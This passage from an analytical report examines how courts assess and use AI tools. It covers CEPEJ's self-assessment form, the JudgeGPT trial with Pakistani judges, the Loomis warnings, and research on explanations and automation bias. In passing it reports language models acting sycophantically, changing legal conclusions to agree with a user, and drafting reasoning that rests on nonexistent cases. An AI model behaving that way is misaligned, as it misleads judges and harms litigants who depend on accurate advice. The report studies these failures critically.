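| 13.4.3. Has anyone taken measures against that discrimination? | No, and none will follow |
| 15. Did the model learn only from official or certified data? | No, and the court can neither justify nor avoid the other data |
| 16. Do safeguards stop anyone altering judicial data before training? | No |
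| 17. Do safeguards keep data and models in secure environments? | No |
| 21. Can outsiders audit the source code? | No, and this is likely to infringe a fair trial or equality between the parties |
| 22. Can outsiders audit the training data? | No, with the same condition |

The form has no pass mark, and a court may go ahead with a tool despite a warning. Some of the questions are still demanding. Question 21 would be hard to answer well for a tool like COMPAS, whose developer has published little about its method. Many more tools may fall short on question 3, because CEPEJ finds that developers of judicial AI often pursue technology for its own sake.

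*Report on the First Use of the Self-Assessment Tool for AI Systems* (Quiniou, 2025) describes how authorities in four countries tried the form in 2024. Spain and Estonia assessed software that transcribes speech, France assessed a program that removes names from judgments, and Italy assessed one that assigns criminal cases. None of these tools advises a judge on a decision. All four were already in use or being introduced, so the pilot could not show whether a warning would stop a purchase. The participants had no difficulty with the form and found it a useful addition to their earlier checks, although several said that some questions suited riskier tools better. Quiniou recommends trying the form on decision-support tools next. He proposed rewording only question 10, on advantages in litigation, and question 21.

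### The questions on user control

Questions 25 to 29 cover the principle "under user control". None of them can lead to the warning.

Question 25 is whether users are clearly told that an AI system is in use. If they are not, the court should add a notice before deployment. The notice will inform a judge who opens the tool herself, but it may not help one who receives a memo that a clerk prepared with the tool, unless the court counts her as a user too.

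Question 26 is whether the tool is likely to give wrong or misleading results. A court that answers truthfully will nearly always say yes, and the form offers three boxes for the court's countermeasures: recommendations to users, explanation of the results, and "other". The form has no question about how often the tool errs, in which kinds of case, or whether the countermeasures work. In the pilot, France's Court of Cassation went further than a recommendation, as its staff had written a second program that alerts human annotators when the software that removes names is less reliable.

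Question 27 asks for accessible documentation, from a list of frequently asked questions to a detailed guide. Question 28 asks for training or awareness materials and lists possible topics, including discrimination, ethics and technical aspects, but not automation bias or recognising a wrong output. A court that lacks either the documentation or the materials should supply them. Question 29 asks whether anyone has developed training for this specific system, but answering "no" has no consequence.

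Two earlier questions also matter for control. Question 8 asks whether users have a human alternative to the tool, whether they have to opt out to get it, and whether anything makes opting out easier. It relates to a risk CEPEJ calls forced use, which arises when the tool is built into the court's process and the opt-out is missing or hard to reach.

CEPEJ's later advice on this is not entirely consistent. Its *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025) say that judges keep the right to opt out of AI suggestions and need not justify departing from them. They also say that judges should not have to activate the system themselves and that procedural law should settle its use in advance. A court could satisfy both provisions by switching the tool on for everyone and letting judges switch it off. But a judge who finds a draft already in the file may read it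 before she thinks of declining it.

Question 9 is whether the tool can systematically provide justified legal grounds. If it cannot, and it is meant to help judges decide, the court should check that judges know about this limit.

The other risk CEPEJ lists under user control is misuse, which means using the system for a purpose nobody envisaged when training it. For example, a judge might use Carter's new-arrest score from the bail hearing to set the length of his sentence. CEPEJ adds that the risk grows when nobody explains to users what the tool is for. Question 28 addresses this by including possible uses among the topics for user training, but the form has no question about how the court would notice misuse.

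### Filling in the form for two tools

Suppose a European court is considering both the PSA and the assistant that drafts tenancy judgments, which its vendor has built on a commercial language model. The main answers might look like this:

| Question | Bail score | Drafting assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Human alternative? | Yes, but the judge must opt out if staff attach the score to every file | Yes, but the judge must opt out if drafts appear automatically |
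| 9. Justified legal grounds? | No, so the court must explain this to judges | The vendor would say yes, because every draft contains reasons |
| 12. Used in decisions about liberty? | Yes | No |
| 15. Only official data? | Probably, since it rests on court records | No, so the court must justify the other data |
| 21. Auditable code? | Yes, the points are public | Probably not |
| 25. Clear indication of use? | Yes, in the title of the report | Yes for whoever opens it, perhaps not for a judge who gets a clerk's draft |
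| 26. Likely errors? | Yes, especially in the violence flag | Yes, including hallucinations |
| 27. Documentation? | Yes, public guides | Yes, the vendor's guide |
| 28. Training materials? | Yes | Yes, if the vendor supplies them |
| 29. Training for this tool? | Yes | Only if the court or vendor develops it |

Question 9 gives an odd result. The bail score contains no legal reasoning, so the form directs the court to consider user control. The assistant produces legal reasoning for everything, even conclusions that rest on a nonexistent case. If the vendor answers "yes", the court skips the follow-up questions, although fluent reasons may be harder to reject than a bare number. A careful assessor would emphasize the word "justified" and answer "no".

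Question 15 is much harder for the assistant to satisfy. Language models usually learn from large amounts of general text, and even in the pilot, three of the four systems used models that outsiders had trained first. A court that wants to use generative AI will therefore often have to answer "no", and the outcome will depend on what the court accepts as a justification.

Question 12 has a follow-up about whether the tool encourages release over incarceration. For the PSA, the answer depends partly on how local officials use the scores. The court has to elaborate only if it answers "yes", in which case it must describe how it calibrated and assessed the tool.

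Both tools can do well on user control with a label, a guide and a training session. Questions 25 to 29 don't cover whether judges depart from the output when it is wrong. If the court gave its judges 20 tenancy drafts with planted errors and they signed 15 unchanged, the answers to all five questions would stay the same.

In CEPEJ's defence, a court that has not yet bought a tool has no record of how its judges use it. But the court can run a trial first, and elsewhere the form already asks for test results. Question 13 asks whether anyone has audited the system for bias, and one of the listed methods is to change a prompt slightly and compare the outputs. The form could include a similar question under user control about what judges did with outputs that the testers knew were wrong.

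### Which tasks the guidance allows

A court also has to choose the tool's tasks. CEPEJ's guidelines limit generative AI to "auxiliary or preparatory tasks" and reserve decisions, legal reasoning and the assessment of evidence for judges. The AI Act's exemption for preparatory tasks relies on a similar distinction. CEPEJ also tells courts to identify a need first and to use generative AI only where other solutions are ineffective or inefficient.

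CEPEJ suggests three phases, following a period of preparation. The first covers work such as copying names and dates into templates, transcribing hearings after they end and answering simple procedural questions from the public. In the second, the tool can write hearing minutes, draft routine orders and compare a claim with the response to find the disputed issues. The third requires a positive evaluation of the earlier phases and a plan for going back. It starts with case-law research and summaries of judgments and appeals, and ends with proposed drafts in highly standardised procedures. CEPEJ would pilot all of this in simple matters, such as fixed money claims where all the evidence is in documents. A pilot of the tenancy assistant might therefore include claims for undisputed rent arrears, but probably not a dispute about damp in which both sides call witnesses.

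Summarising therefore comes later in the sequence than drafting routine orders, even though it looks like clerical work. Many courts have not followed this sequence. In October 2025, CEPEJ surveyed its network of national contacts and received replies from 33 of 43 states. Courts in 46% of them were using generative AI, and summarising documents was among the uses they mentioned most often. None mentioned using it to produce numerical estimates of legal outcomes.

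The guidelines rule out generative AI for some tasks, including novel questions of interpretation and constitutional review of laws. Cases that involve minors, fundamental rights or loss of liberty require full human involvement, with AI limited to "technical support functions". In a case like Carter's, the guidelines would allow software to transcribe the hearing, but it is doubtful that they would allow it to summarize his file.

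CEPEJ counts 33 of the 51 tools added to its resource centre in 2025 as decision support, a category that includes both programs that summarise texts and programs that calculate scales for sentences and compensation. It also reports that countries have no systematic way of collecting data on how these tools affect the work of courts. There are reports of faster work but, so far, no evidence of fairer or more accurate decisions.

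### What judges say they use AI for

The best recent figures come from a survey of American federal judges. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues surveyed a random sample of 502 judges in December 2025 and received 112 responses. The research team says that, to its knowledge, this is the first study of federal judges' AI use based on a random sample (Northwestern University, *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools*, 2026).

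More than 60% of the judges had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22.4% did so every week or day. They reported these uses, among others:

| Use | Share of judges |
|---|---|
| Legal research | 30.0% |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% |
| Drafting documents not filed in cases | 7.3% |
| Informing decisions | 4.5% |
| Editing documents filed in cases | 2.7% |
| Drafting documents filed in cases | 1.8% |
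| Making decisions | 1.8% |

The last line represents two judges, who may have misread the option or defined making a decision very broadly. Thirty-three judges used AI for research, but only five said that it informed their decisions, so at least 28 of the 33 did not think of research as informing a decision.

Judges who explained their rules differed on which tasks AI should do. One lets clerks use AI for research but does not allow AI "to reason or write for us". Another encourages using it to summarize data but discourages using it for legal analysis. A third rules out using it for research or for drafting orders. A fourth sometimes suggests in a brainstorming session that AI could provide "a first cut at the answer", which is hard to distinguish from reasoning.

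A third of the judges permit AI use in their chambers, 20.4% formally prohibit it and 24.1% have no official policy. About 40% said that others in their chambers used AI for legal research, but Jaitley and colleagues expect judges to under-report this use because they may not know about it. One judge used no AI tools but received research findings from a spouse who did.

Fewer than one in four of the selected judges replied to the survey, and only six of the respondents sat on courts of appeals. Judges with a strong interest in AI may have been more willing to answer, and judges uneasy about their own use of it may have been less willing. The survey is therefore more reliable on which uses are common than on exact percentages.

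### Whether support already shapes the decision

The distinction between support and judgment depends on a judge being able to receive a summary or an analysis and still decide independently. Oisin Suttle, a legal scholar at Maynooth University in Ireland, doubts this. In Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"*, he responds to a British government plan to give Crown Court judges AI assistants. Even if a model that does research and case analysis doesn't make the decision, he argues, "it is shaping the decisions that human decision-makers make", and time pressure makes this worse.

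Part of his concern comes from an experiment on how easily arguments sway AI models. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, took 15 real appeals in which the judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four language models acted as advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side. Then 20 model set-ups acted as judges. Each received the facts, the legal question and one argument per side, always from two different advocates, and had to name the winner.

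Because each advocate appeared at random on either side, it should have won about half its cases if the quality of the argument made no difference. For a pair of advocates, the researchers measured persuadability as

p₂ = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

where m₁ and m₂ are the two advocates' wins and n is the number of trials. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 cases, the result is |75 − 25| / 200 = 0.25. The scale runs from 0, when they win equally often, to 0.5, when one always wins.

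Averaged over all pairs, the stronger advocate won between 58% and about 70% of the time, depending on the judge model. In the most unequal pairings, the figure ranged from 63% to over 90%. Some of this advantage is desirable, since a hearing is pointless if a better argument makes no difference. The researchers also had an advocate model argue against itself, with only one side given a summary of the arguments from the real case. That side won more often in all eight match-ups, although only one of the differences was individually statistically significant. So legal content seems to matter to some extent, but the study cannot separate its effect from that of style.

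Some results are harder to defend, because the winner changed when only the order of presentation did. Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties and their arguments in the trials with the most unequal pair of advocates, and the winner changed in 11% to 58% of them, depending on the model. For the large commercial models, the range was 11% to 18%. The 58% came from a small model, GPT-5-nano on its lowest reasoning setting, which had also looked the least persuadable. It had apparently been choosing more or less at random, so a low persuadability score is not reassuring on its own.

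The researchers also tested how a model responds to an argument from only one side. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a large reasoning budget, changed its answer in 11% of trials when given an argument against its earlier conclusion, and in 55% when the conversation also showed that earlier answer. The researchers attribute this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. A judge who tests an assistant's analysis by arguing against it may therefore get agreement instead of a second opinion.

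A defender of these tools can reply that judges have always worked with other people's summaries. Clerks write memos that leave things out, and advocates are paid to influence the decision, yet nobody says the clerk or the advocate decided the case.

The comparison with advocates is weak because a judge knows whose side an advocate is on and the opponent can answer, whereas a generated analysis looks neutral and the parties may never see it. If the analysis favours the better-written brief, it passes that bias on to the judge, who doesn't know its source.

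Clerks are a fairer comparison, because they also present their work as neutral and the parties rarely see it. However, a judge gets to know her clerk's weaknesses, and those weaknesses affect only her own cases. An assistant that tends to miss a certain kind of argument may do so in every court that bought it.

The experiment doesn't show whether AI is worse than a clerk. Suttle and Lillis did not test human judges, used only hard cases and asked the models for a verdict, which is a different task from writing a summary. People are not very consistent either. Two law graduates who compared the persuasiveness of 180 pairs of arguments agreed on only 100. Newer models may also be more consistent than those in the experiment.

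Suttle and Lillis want anyone who deploys such a tool to take its persuadability and stability into account. A court can check part of this before buying the tool by running 50 closed files through it twice, reversing the order of the parties' briefs the second time, and counting how often the analysis favours a different side.

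## Informing judges and staff through warnings, explanations and training

After a court has chosen a tool and decided which tasks to use it for, it still has to make sure that users know what kinds of errors the tool makes. It can attach a warning to the output, have the tool show the reasons for its output or its level of confidence, or train users. Researchers have tested all three approaches. The largest test of training involved working judges, while the research on warnings and explanations mostly used members of the public.

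### The warnings in State v. Loomis

The best-known rule on warnings comes from the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State v. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors had accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied involvement in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high-risk, and the trial judge mentioned the rating when sentencing him to prison.

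Loomis argued that using his COMPAS score violated his right to due process because the developer kept its method secret, which prevented him from challenging the score's scientific validity, and because the program took his gender into account. The court ruled against him, concluding that a judge may consider a COMPAS score "if used properly, observing the limitations and cautions set forth herein" (opinion text published by FindLaw).

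Under these limitations, a judge may not use the score to decide whether to send someone to prison or for how long. The score may help a judge decide whether an offender can safely serve a sentence in the community, but it may not be the determinative factor. The judge must also name other factors that independently support the sentence.

The cautions are the warnings. Every presentence report that contains a COMPAS score must tell the judge that:

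- the developer has treated its method as a trade secret and has not disclosed how it weighs the factors or calculates the scores
- the scores rest on group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual
- some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher-risk
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin
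- the developer designed COMPAS for decisions by the prison authorities about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The third warning reflects a debate that was only weeks old. *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (ProPublica, 2016) notes that the court cited ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS.

All five warnings give judges reasons to doubt a COMPAS score, but none indicates how much to doubt it. A judge who reads that "some studies" have raised questions about minority offenders' scores doesn't learn how large the disparity was or in which direction to adjust a particular score. A 2017 *Harvard Law Review* comment on the case similarly doubted that the warnings would make judges more sceptical, because they did not convey how serious the criticisms of COMPAS were and judges had little other information to go on. Justice Shirley Abrahamson of the Wisconsin Supreme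 Court wrote in a separate opinion that the court's own lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case.

### Whether the warnings change decisions

*Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested the Wisconsin warnings on 878 Americans with jury experience. The study used 50 past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. In the basic version, participants first judged each case on their own and then saw the machine's prediction, with or without the warnings.

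The warnings affected participants' estimates of the risk and their confidence in those estimates, but not whether they granted bail or how well they identified the defendants who went on to reoffend. One possible reason is that bail is a yes-or-no decision. If a warning lowers a judge's estimate of a defendant's risk from 60% to 55%, but she would only detain him above 70%, she will still grant bail.

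The researchers then rewrote the warnings in plain language and added that the machine's predictions were not very accurate, but the results were essentially the same. This counts against the idea that the Wisconsin warnings fail only because they are vague. Whether participants saw the prediction from the start or first judged the case alone also made no difference to the bail decision.

Only a much stronger version, which combined payment for correct answers, feedback and striking graphical warnings, clearly reduced how often participants followed the advice. But they departed from it more when it was closer to the truth. This is algorithm aversion, and counting overrides would not reveal it.

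The participants were not judges, their answers affected no real defendant, and they decided about bail, whereas *Loomis* is about sentencing. Professional judges might take the warnings more seriously, but a judge who sentences people every week sees the same five statements in every report and may soon stop reading them.

The warnings could still be useful to defence lawyers. A lawyer who reads that nobody has validated the tool locally can ask the judge to give the score little weight, and the judge may respond to that argument even if she no longer notices the printed warning.

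### Whether explanations improve reliance

An explanation is meant to show the user why the tool produced a particular output. It can be a list of the facts that raised or lowered a score, but with a language model it is usually more text generated by the model.

Seeing how a formula works doesn't necessarily help people catch its mistakes. For *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a statistical model. Participants who could see how a simple model weighed each feature were better at predicting its estimates, but they did not follow it more closely, and they were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers suspect that these participants had too much information. A public table of points is valuable to Carter's lawyer,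 but this result suggests that printing the whole table on the judge's report might be a bad idea.

*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) used a task closer to a court's work. Participants predicted outcomes for pretrial release and for loans, using a risk score presented in several ways, including with an explanation. Some presentations improved predictions, but none led participants to adjust their reliance on the tool to how well it was performing.

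The main danger of explanations for generated text is that they persuade people of wrong answers as well as right ones. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people answer questions from the American law school admission test with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct, and did not improve the accuracy of the person and AI together.

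Explanations can also lead people to rely on language models when they are wrong. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. Participants relied less on incorrect answers when the model provided sources or its explanation contradicted itself. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers and colleagues, 2025) found that people overestimated how accurate a model's answers were, and that longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length added no accuracy.

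*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2024) offers a reason for these results. It argues that an explanation helps a decision-maker only to the extent that she can use it to check whether the advice is right. On this view, the most useful part of Carter's report is the entry for a missed hearing last year, because his lawyer can show that it belongs to another man. A paragraph on why missed hearings predict future ones would make the score more convincing without helping anyone find the mistake.

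For the tenancy assistant, a link to the exact lease clause would pass this test, while three more paragraphs of reasoning might not. However, a link only helps if the judge opens it, and even a real source may not support the sentence it is attached to.

Showing the tool's confidence is more promising, but the evidence is mixed. Steyvers and colleagues narrowed the gap between perceived and actual accuracy by changing the wording of explanations to match the model's internal confidence. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) ran an earlier experiment on predicting people's incomes, reported in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*. A confidence score helped participants trust the AI more when it was more likely to be right, but it did not make their final decisions more accurate. One likely reason is that knowing the AI's confidence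 is low helps little unless the person knows the answer herself. A judge probably knows more about leases than those participants knew about strangers' incomes, so confidence scores may work better in court, but this still has to be tested.

### A course for judges in Pakistan

The most extensive evidence on training comes from Pakistan, which has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people and had about 1.86 million cases pending in its trial courts in 2024. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) tested a chatbot, JudgeGPT, with 1,559 judges, roughly half of the country's trial judiciary. The researchers built the chatbot with the Federal Judicial Academy, which trains Pakistan's judges.

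JudgeGPT uses OpenAI's GPT-4 models. When a judge enters a question, a search program looks through 128,292 judicial opinions and 943 statutes, picks the ten most relevant passages and adds them to the question. The model then writes an answer with footnotes that link to the passages. It has hidden instructions to cite only cases it has been given. Providing sources reduced reliance on wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment, and JudgeGPT already does this.

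The researchers divided the judges into three groups. The first got JudgeGPT and a course on how to use it, the second got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third got only the general course.

Ash, one of the researchers, taught the targeted course in six 90-minute evening lectures on Zoom over three weeks. The course also included five home assignments and a final project. Judges learned what language models can and can't do, saw helpful and problematic answers, and practised research, summarising and drafting. They repeatedly checked answers against the sources. The course recommended improving existing text and summarising as valuable, low-risk uses, and warned that legal questions not tied to a specific law or precedent were especially likely to produce hallucinations.

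The general course was the same length and also covered the limits and biases of AI, but it did not teach judges how to use JudgeGPT. Both courses offered certificates, and the best 1% of participants could win an invitation to a symposium in Zurich. More than 95% of the judges submitted at least one assignment.

| | JudgeGPT and targeted course | JudgeGPT and general course | General course only |
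|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 1,197 | 180 | 182 |
| Start of course | March 2024, September 2024 or February 2025 | February 2025 | February 2025 |
| Logins per judge after 40 weeks | Nearly 60 | About 20 | No access |
| Prompts per judge after 40 weeks | More than 200 | Fewer than 50 | No access |
| Judges who say they often use generative AI | 13 percentage points above the last group | 5 points above, which could be chance | 55% |

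Judges who took the targeted course used the tool much more than those who did not. Some of this difference arose because the course required judges to use AI in their assignments, but the gap kept widening long after the course ended. According to an IEEE Spectrum article reproduced in Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026), judges without the targeted training tended to use the tool for about a month and then stop.

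Many judges who received training also eventually stopped using the tool. In Mehmood and colleagues' usage records, 376 of 499 accounts were active in March 2024 and 206 of 507 in August. In May 2026, 234 of 1,531 accounts were active, or about 15%. These later figures include the judges who took the general course.

The last column shows that 55% of the judges without access to JudgeGPT said they used GPT or another AI system in their judicial work at least once or twice a week. Before the trial, only about a quarter of all participants had been familiar with such models. A court that withholds an official tool may therefore still have many judges using AI, without sources from local case law or training in how to check the answers.

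Judges who received JudgeGPT along with lectures about hallucination and bias did not end up less favourable to AI than judges who received only the tool. Support for using generative AI in court rose by about 0.22 points on a four-point scale in both groups.

### How comparable the groups were

The researchers assigned the 1,559 judges in two draws. According to the trial's design document, also called *Courts of Tomorrow* (2024), 979 judges signed up first. The first draw, in February 2024, gave 487 of them immediate access and put the other 492 in a later course. Another 580 judges then signed up out of interest in the tool, and the second draw, in October, divided them into groups of 218, 180 and 182. The two groups without the targeted course therefore consist entirely of late registrants.

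Those judges differed somewhat from the first group. For example, they rated their legal research ability at about 6.2 out of 10, compared with 6.7 in the first group. The fairest comparison is with the 218 judges who took the targeted course after the same draw. In that comparison, the increase in frequent AI use shrinks from 13 to about 8 percentage points and could be due to chance. The gap in logins and prompts is probably too large for the differences between the groups to explain.

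The design document also says that judges on the general course would see a warning about hallucinations in JudgeGPT. Mehmood and colleagues do not mention this warning in their paper. If it did appear, it could partly explain the lower use in that group, and the trial would compare a course against a warning rather than against nothing.

### The rise in resolved cases

Pakistan publishes the number of resolved cases by district, not by judge. To find out whether JudgeGPT made courts faster, the researchers calculated what share of each district's judges had taken the targeted course in March 2024. They then compared changes in resolved cases across 118 districts, using data for 2021 to 2024:

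resolved cases = β × (share of trained judges) × (1 in 2024, otherwise 0) + district effect + year effect + controls

The district effect accounts for lasting differences between districts, and the year effect for changes that affected the whole country. The controls are the numbers of sitting judges and vacant posts. The estimate for β is 9,239, the number of additional cases a district would resolve each year if its share of trained judges rose from 0 to 1. In the median district, the share was about 0.2, so the estimated gain is 0.2 × 9,239, or about 1,848 cases a year. That is 6.3% of the roughly 29,200 cases the average district resolved each year.

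Judges did not report longer hours or a heavier workload. David Autor, an MIT economist who did not co-write the paper, called the 6.3% figure credible in the IEEE Spectrum article.

The estimated size of the effect may be unreliable, because the paper's summary statistics give the share of trained judges an average of 1.68 and a maximum of 48, although a share cannot be larger than 1. The paper does not explain this. It may only be a mistake in the table, but if some of the values used in the calculation were numbers of judges instead of shares, large districts would have much higher values than small ones.

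That would be a serious problem because courts nationwide resolved about 50% more cases in 2024 than in 2023, and the year effect subtracts the same number of cases from every district. If every district had resolved 50% more cases, one with 100,000 cases would have gained 50,000 and one with 10,000 would have gained 5,000. JudgeGPT would then seem to have increased the larger district's output even if it had done nothing.

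The researchers found no significant relationship between the share of trained judges and districts' earlier characteristics. The result stayed positive when they left out any one region, and also when they used the logarithm of the number of trained judges, though it was then much less certain.

The implied gain per judge also seems high. In their cost-effectiveness calculation, the researchers convert their estimate into 38.5 additional cases a month for each trained judge, on top of a normal 115. But records from March to August 2024, when the first group had the tool, show only about 28 prompts a month per account, so each prompt would have produced more than one additional resolved case on average. This is possible, because a judge can reuse a good template for many similar orders and the course may have improved work habits in other ways, but it makes the size of the result less trustworthy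 than its direction.

The 6.3% gain is also an estimate for the tool and the course together, so it can't be attributed to training alone. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* reports that most of the gains disappear without training. This fits the data on use, but the court statistics end in December 2024, and judges on the general course received JudgeGPT only in February 2025, so nobody yet knows how many more cases they resolved with it.

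### Appeals and the quality of judgments

A judge can resolve more cases by deciding them carelessly, so the researchers also looked at appeals to another judge within the trial courts. Where the share of judges who had taken the course was 20 percentage points higher, there were about 0.15 fewer appeals per 1,000 resolved cases, compared with an average of about 19. This decline is uncertain and is not statistically significant after the strictest corrections, so the safest conclusion is that appeals did not visibly increase.

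Appeals are a weak measure of accuracy. A party may lack the money to appeal or may not notice that the judgment rests on a misread precedent. The data also cover only about nine months after the first course. Higher courts can take years to reverse a decision, and Mehmood and colleagues could not observe such reversals.

To assess judgment quality, the researchers collected about 4,000 opinions that participating judges had written before and after the course. When they registered the trial in *Courts of Tomorrow*, Ash and Mehmood (2024) had expected the Federal Judicial Academy to provide randomly selected judgments. They listed judgment quality as a primary outcome and resolved cases as a secondary one. Because Pakistan does not systematically digitise lower-court judgments, the judges instead submitted the opinions themselves as part of the course, and they may have chosen work they were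 proud of.

GPT-5-mini, another OpenAI model, compared earlier and later judgments by the same judge without being told which was which. It picked the later one as better in about 59% of comparisons for judges with the targeted course and 42% for the group without JudgeGPT. This comparison covers only 259 judges, and the difference could be due to chance.

Two Pakistani lawyers checked 90 of the pairs. They agreed with the model about 71% of the time and with each other 73% of the time, so the model predicted a lawyer's opinion nearly as well as another lawyer did. But the lawyers and the model had only the finished texts, so they could assess whether the facts were clearly presented but not whether they matched the evidence. A judgment that misreported a witness statement could therefore have won the comparison because its grammar was better.

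The opinions' length and readability did not change noticeably, and the researchers found no increase in gender bias or pro-Muslim bias in their language. Detection software classified 15% of the text from the group without JudgeGPT as AI-generated, and about 8.5 percentage points more of the trained judges' text.

The paper warns in its ethics appendix that access without training may reduce the quality of judgments. The trial does not support this warning, because its estimate for the group with access but no training is positive and very uncertain. John Zeleznikow, a professor of law and technology at La Trobe University in Australia, told IEEE Spectrum that the tool helps judges handle more cases more quickly, but that it is less clear whether the quality of justice is better.

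### What judges asked the tool to do

The chat logs are the best evidence on whether the course changed how judges worked. A language model sorted the judges' prompts by task and by the role the judge gave the tool. Judges on the targeted course used JudgeGPT more for improving text and summarising than judges on the general course did, and less for open-ended legal questions, as the lecturer had recommended.

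Open-ended questions were still the largest category, at about 40% of an average judge's use. Improving text made up 17%, generating new text 15%, searching for sources 12% and summarising 4%.

Summarising may also be less safe than the course suggested. One participating judge told IEEE Spectrum that they now ask JudgeGPT for "the crux" of a precedent instead of reading ten pages of it. The English guidance would still require that judge to read the ten pages.

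In about a fifth of prompts, judges delegated a substantial part of their work. They supplied the facts and asked the tool to choose the outcome, produce the reasoning or write the opinion, with little input of their own. In one example, a judge described a man suing his brother over a business that the man said had belonged to their late father. The brother said he had founded it himself. The judge then asked, "what should be the fate of case?"

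According to the IEEE Spectrum article, training lowered the proportion of inappropriate delegation. The paper says, more cautiously, that the targeted course encouraged judges to decide for themselves and then have JudgeGPT carry out the decision. It gives no figure for a fall in delegation.

Even if the proportion of prompts that delegate the decision or the reasoning fell, the number per judge probably rose. If a fifth of a trained judge's 200 prompts were of this kind, that would be 40. A judge on the general course sent fewer than 50 prompts in the same period, so more than 80% of them would have had to be of this kind to reach 40. If a course makes judges use a tool four times as much, the share of these prompts must fall by three quarters to keep their number constant.

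The category for tasks that the judge has already decided may also include tasks where JudgeGPT has to supply the reasons for the decision. One of the examples given to the model that sorted the prompts was "The defendant is acquitted. Draft the order," which states the outcome but no reasons. CEPEJ's guidelines reserve legal reasoning for judges, so this task would probably count as delegation under them.

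### Whether trained judges checked the answers

The most important habit the course tried to teach was checking answers against their sources, but the trial did not measure whether judges acquired it. The researchers classified use from the judges' prompts alone, without JudgeGPT's answers, so they could not tell whether a judge who asked for a precedent read it in full or copied the citation unread. They do not report how often the tool hallucinated, how often judges opened the footnotes, or how often a wrong answer ended up in a judgment.

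The trial gives good evidence that practical training makes judges use a tool more, and some evidence that it shifts their use towards the tasks their teachers recommend. It does not show that trained judges are better at recognising a wrong answer, the skill an informed user most needs. A court with a similar tool could start to find out by recording whether judges open the cited passages before they use an answer.

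## Ordering the steps of a decision so that a judge can depart from the advice

A judge who understands a tool and is allowed to reject its advice can still find it hard to do so. The difficulty depends largely on when she sees the advice, how much work it takes to depart from it, whom she must explain the departure to, and what happens to her if the decision turns out badly. The court settles most of this when it sets up the software and plans the hearing.

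### Seeing the advice before or after forming a view

Prison officials in Catalonia use a program called RisCanvi to assess how likely inmates are to reoffend. It shows a risk level, and the official clicks a button to confirm or modify it, without having to state an independent view. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people decide better if they judge a case before seeing an AI's advice.

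In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read about three crimes, each with seven witness statements that pointed towards guilt or innocence. A fictitious AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low, and was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third. One group saw the AI's rating, confirmed or modified it, and then gave their own judgment. The other group gave their own judgment first and then confirmed or modified the rating. Everyone could answer "high", "medium" or "low".

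In the third case, 66.2% of the people who judged before seeing the wrong rating gave the right answer, compared with 36.8% of those who judged after seeing it. The first group then saw the rating, and both groups could confirm or modify their answers. After this step, the share of right answers in the first group fell to 43.2%, compared with 34.2% in the second, a difference that could be due to chance.

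At that step, only 25 of the 150 people gave the AI's wrong answer, while 58 gave the right one and 67 chose "medium". Some of those 67 may have been unsure even without the AI, but others probably compromised between the evidence and the bad advice.

The second experiment had 260 participants, nine cases, clearer evidence and a scale from 0 to 100. The AI was wrong in three cases. When the witnesses in those cases pointed to innocence, people who judged before seeing the AI's rating put the probability of guilt at 18 on average, compared with 28 for people who judged after seeing it. When the witnesses pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 and 71. The advantage of judging first again did not last after people saw the AI's rating, when 31.3% of those who had judged first got all three cases right, compared with 29.5% of the others.

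Delaying the advice may also make judgments less accurate when the advice is good. In the first experiment, 63.2% of the people who saw the AI's rating first judged both of the other cases correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who judged without it. The second experiment found no significant difference of this kind.

None of this shows directly what judges would do. The participants were members of the public, and only 12 of the 150 in the first experiment reported any work or study in the field of justice. Participants also decided about past guilt rather than future risk.

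Other experiments give more support to having people judge before they see the advice. Agudo and colleagues report that in Green and Chen's study of pretrial predictions, the most accurate participants were those who made an estimate, saw the score and then made a second estimate. In a nutrition task by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), people who answered before seeing wrong AI advice also did better than those who saw the advice first. The final step may explain part of the difference in results. Green and Chen's participants made a fresh estimate, whereas users of the RisCanvi-style screen see the machine's answer and decide whether to change it. A court that wants judges to decide first should probably show them their own provisional decision at the end, with the tool's advice beside it.

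The main argument for showing a score early is that judges' first impressions are also unreliable. *The Intuitive-Override Model*, an article based on interviews with judges who use the PSA, treats pretrial decisions as mostly fast and intuitive, and suggests that objective criteria can correct them. A judge who has already entered electronic tagging because Carter looked insolent may defend that choice when the score appears.

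### How strongly numbers anchor judges

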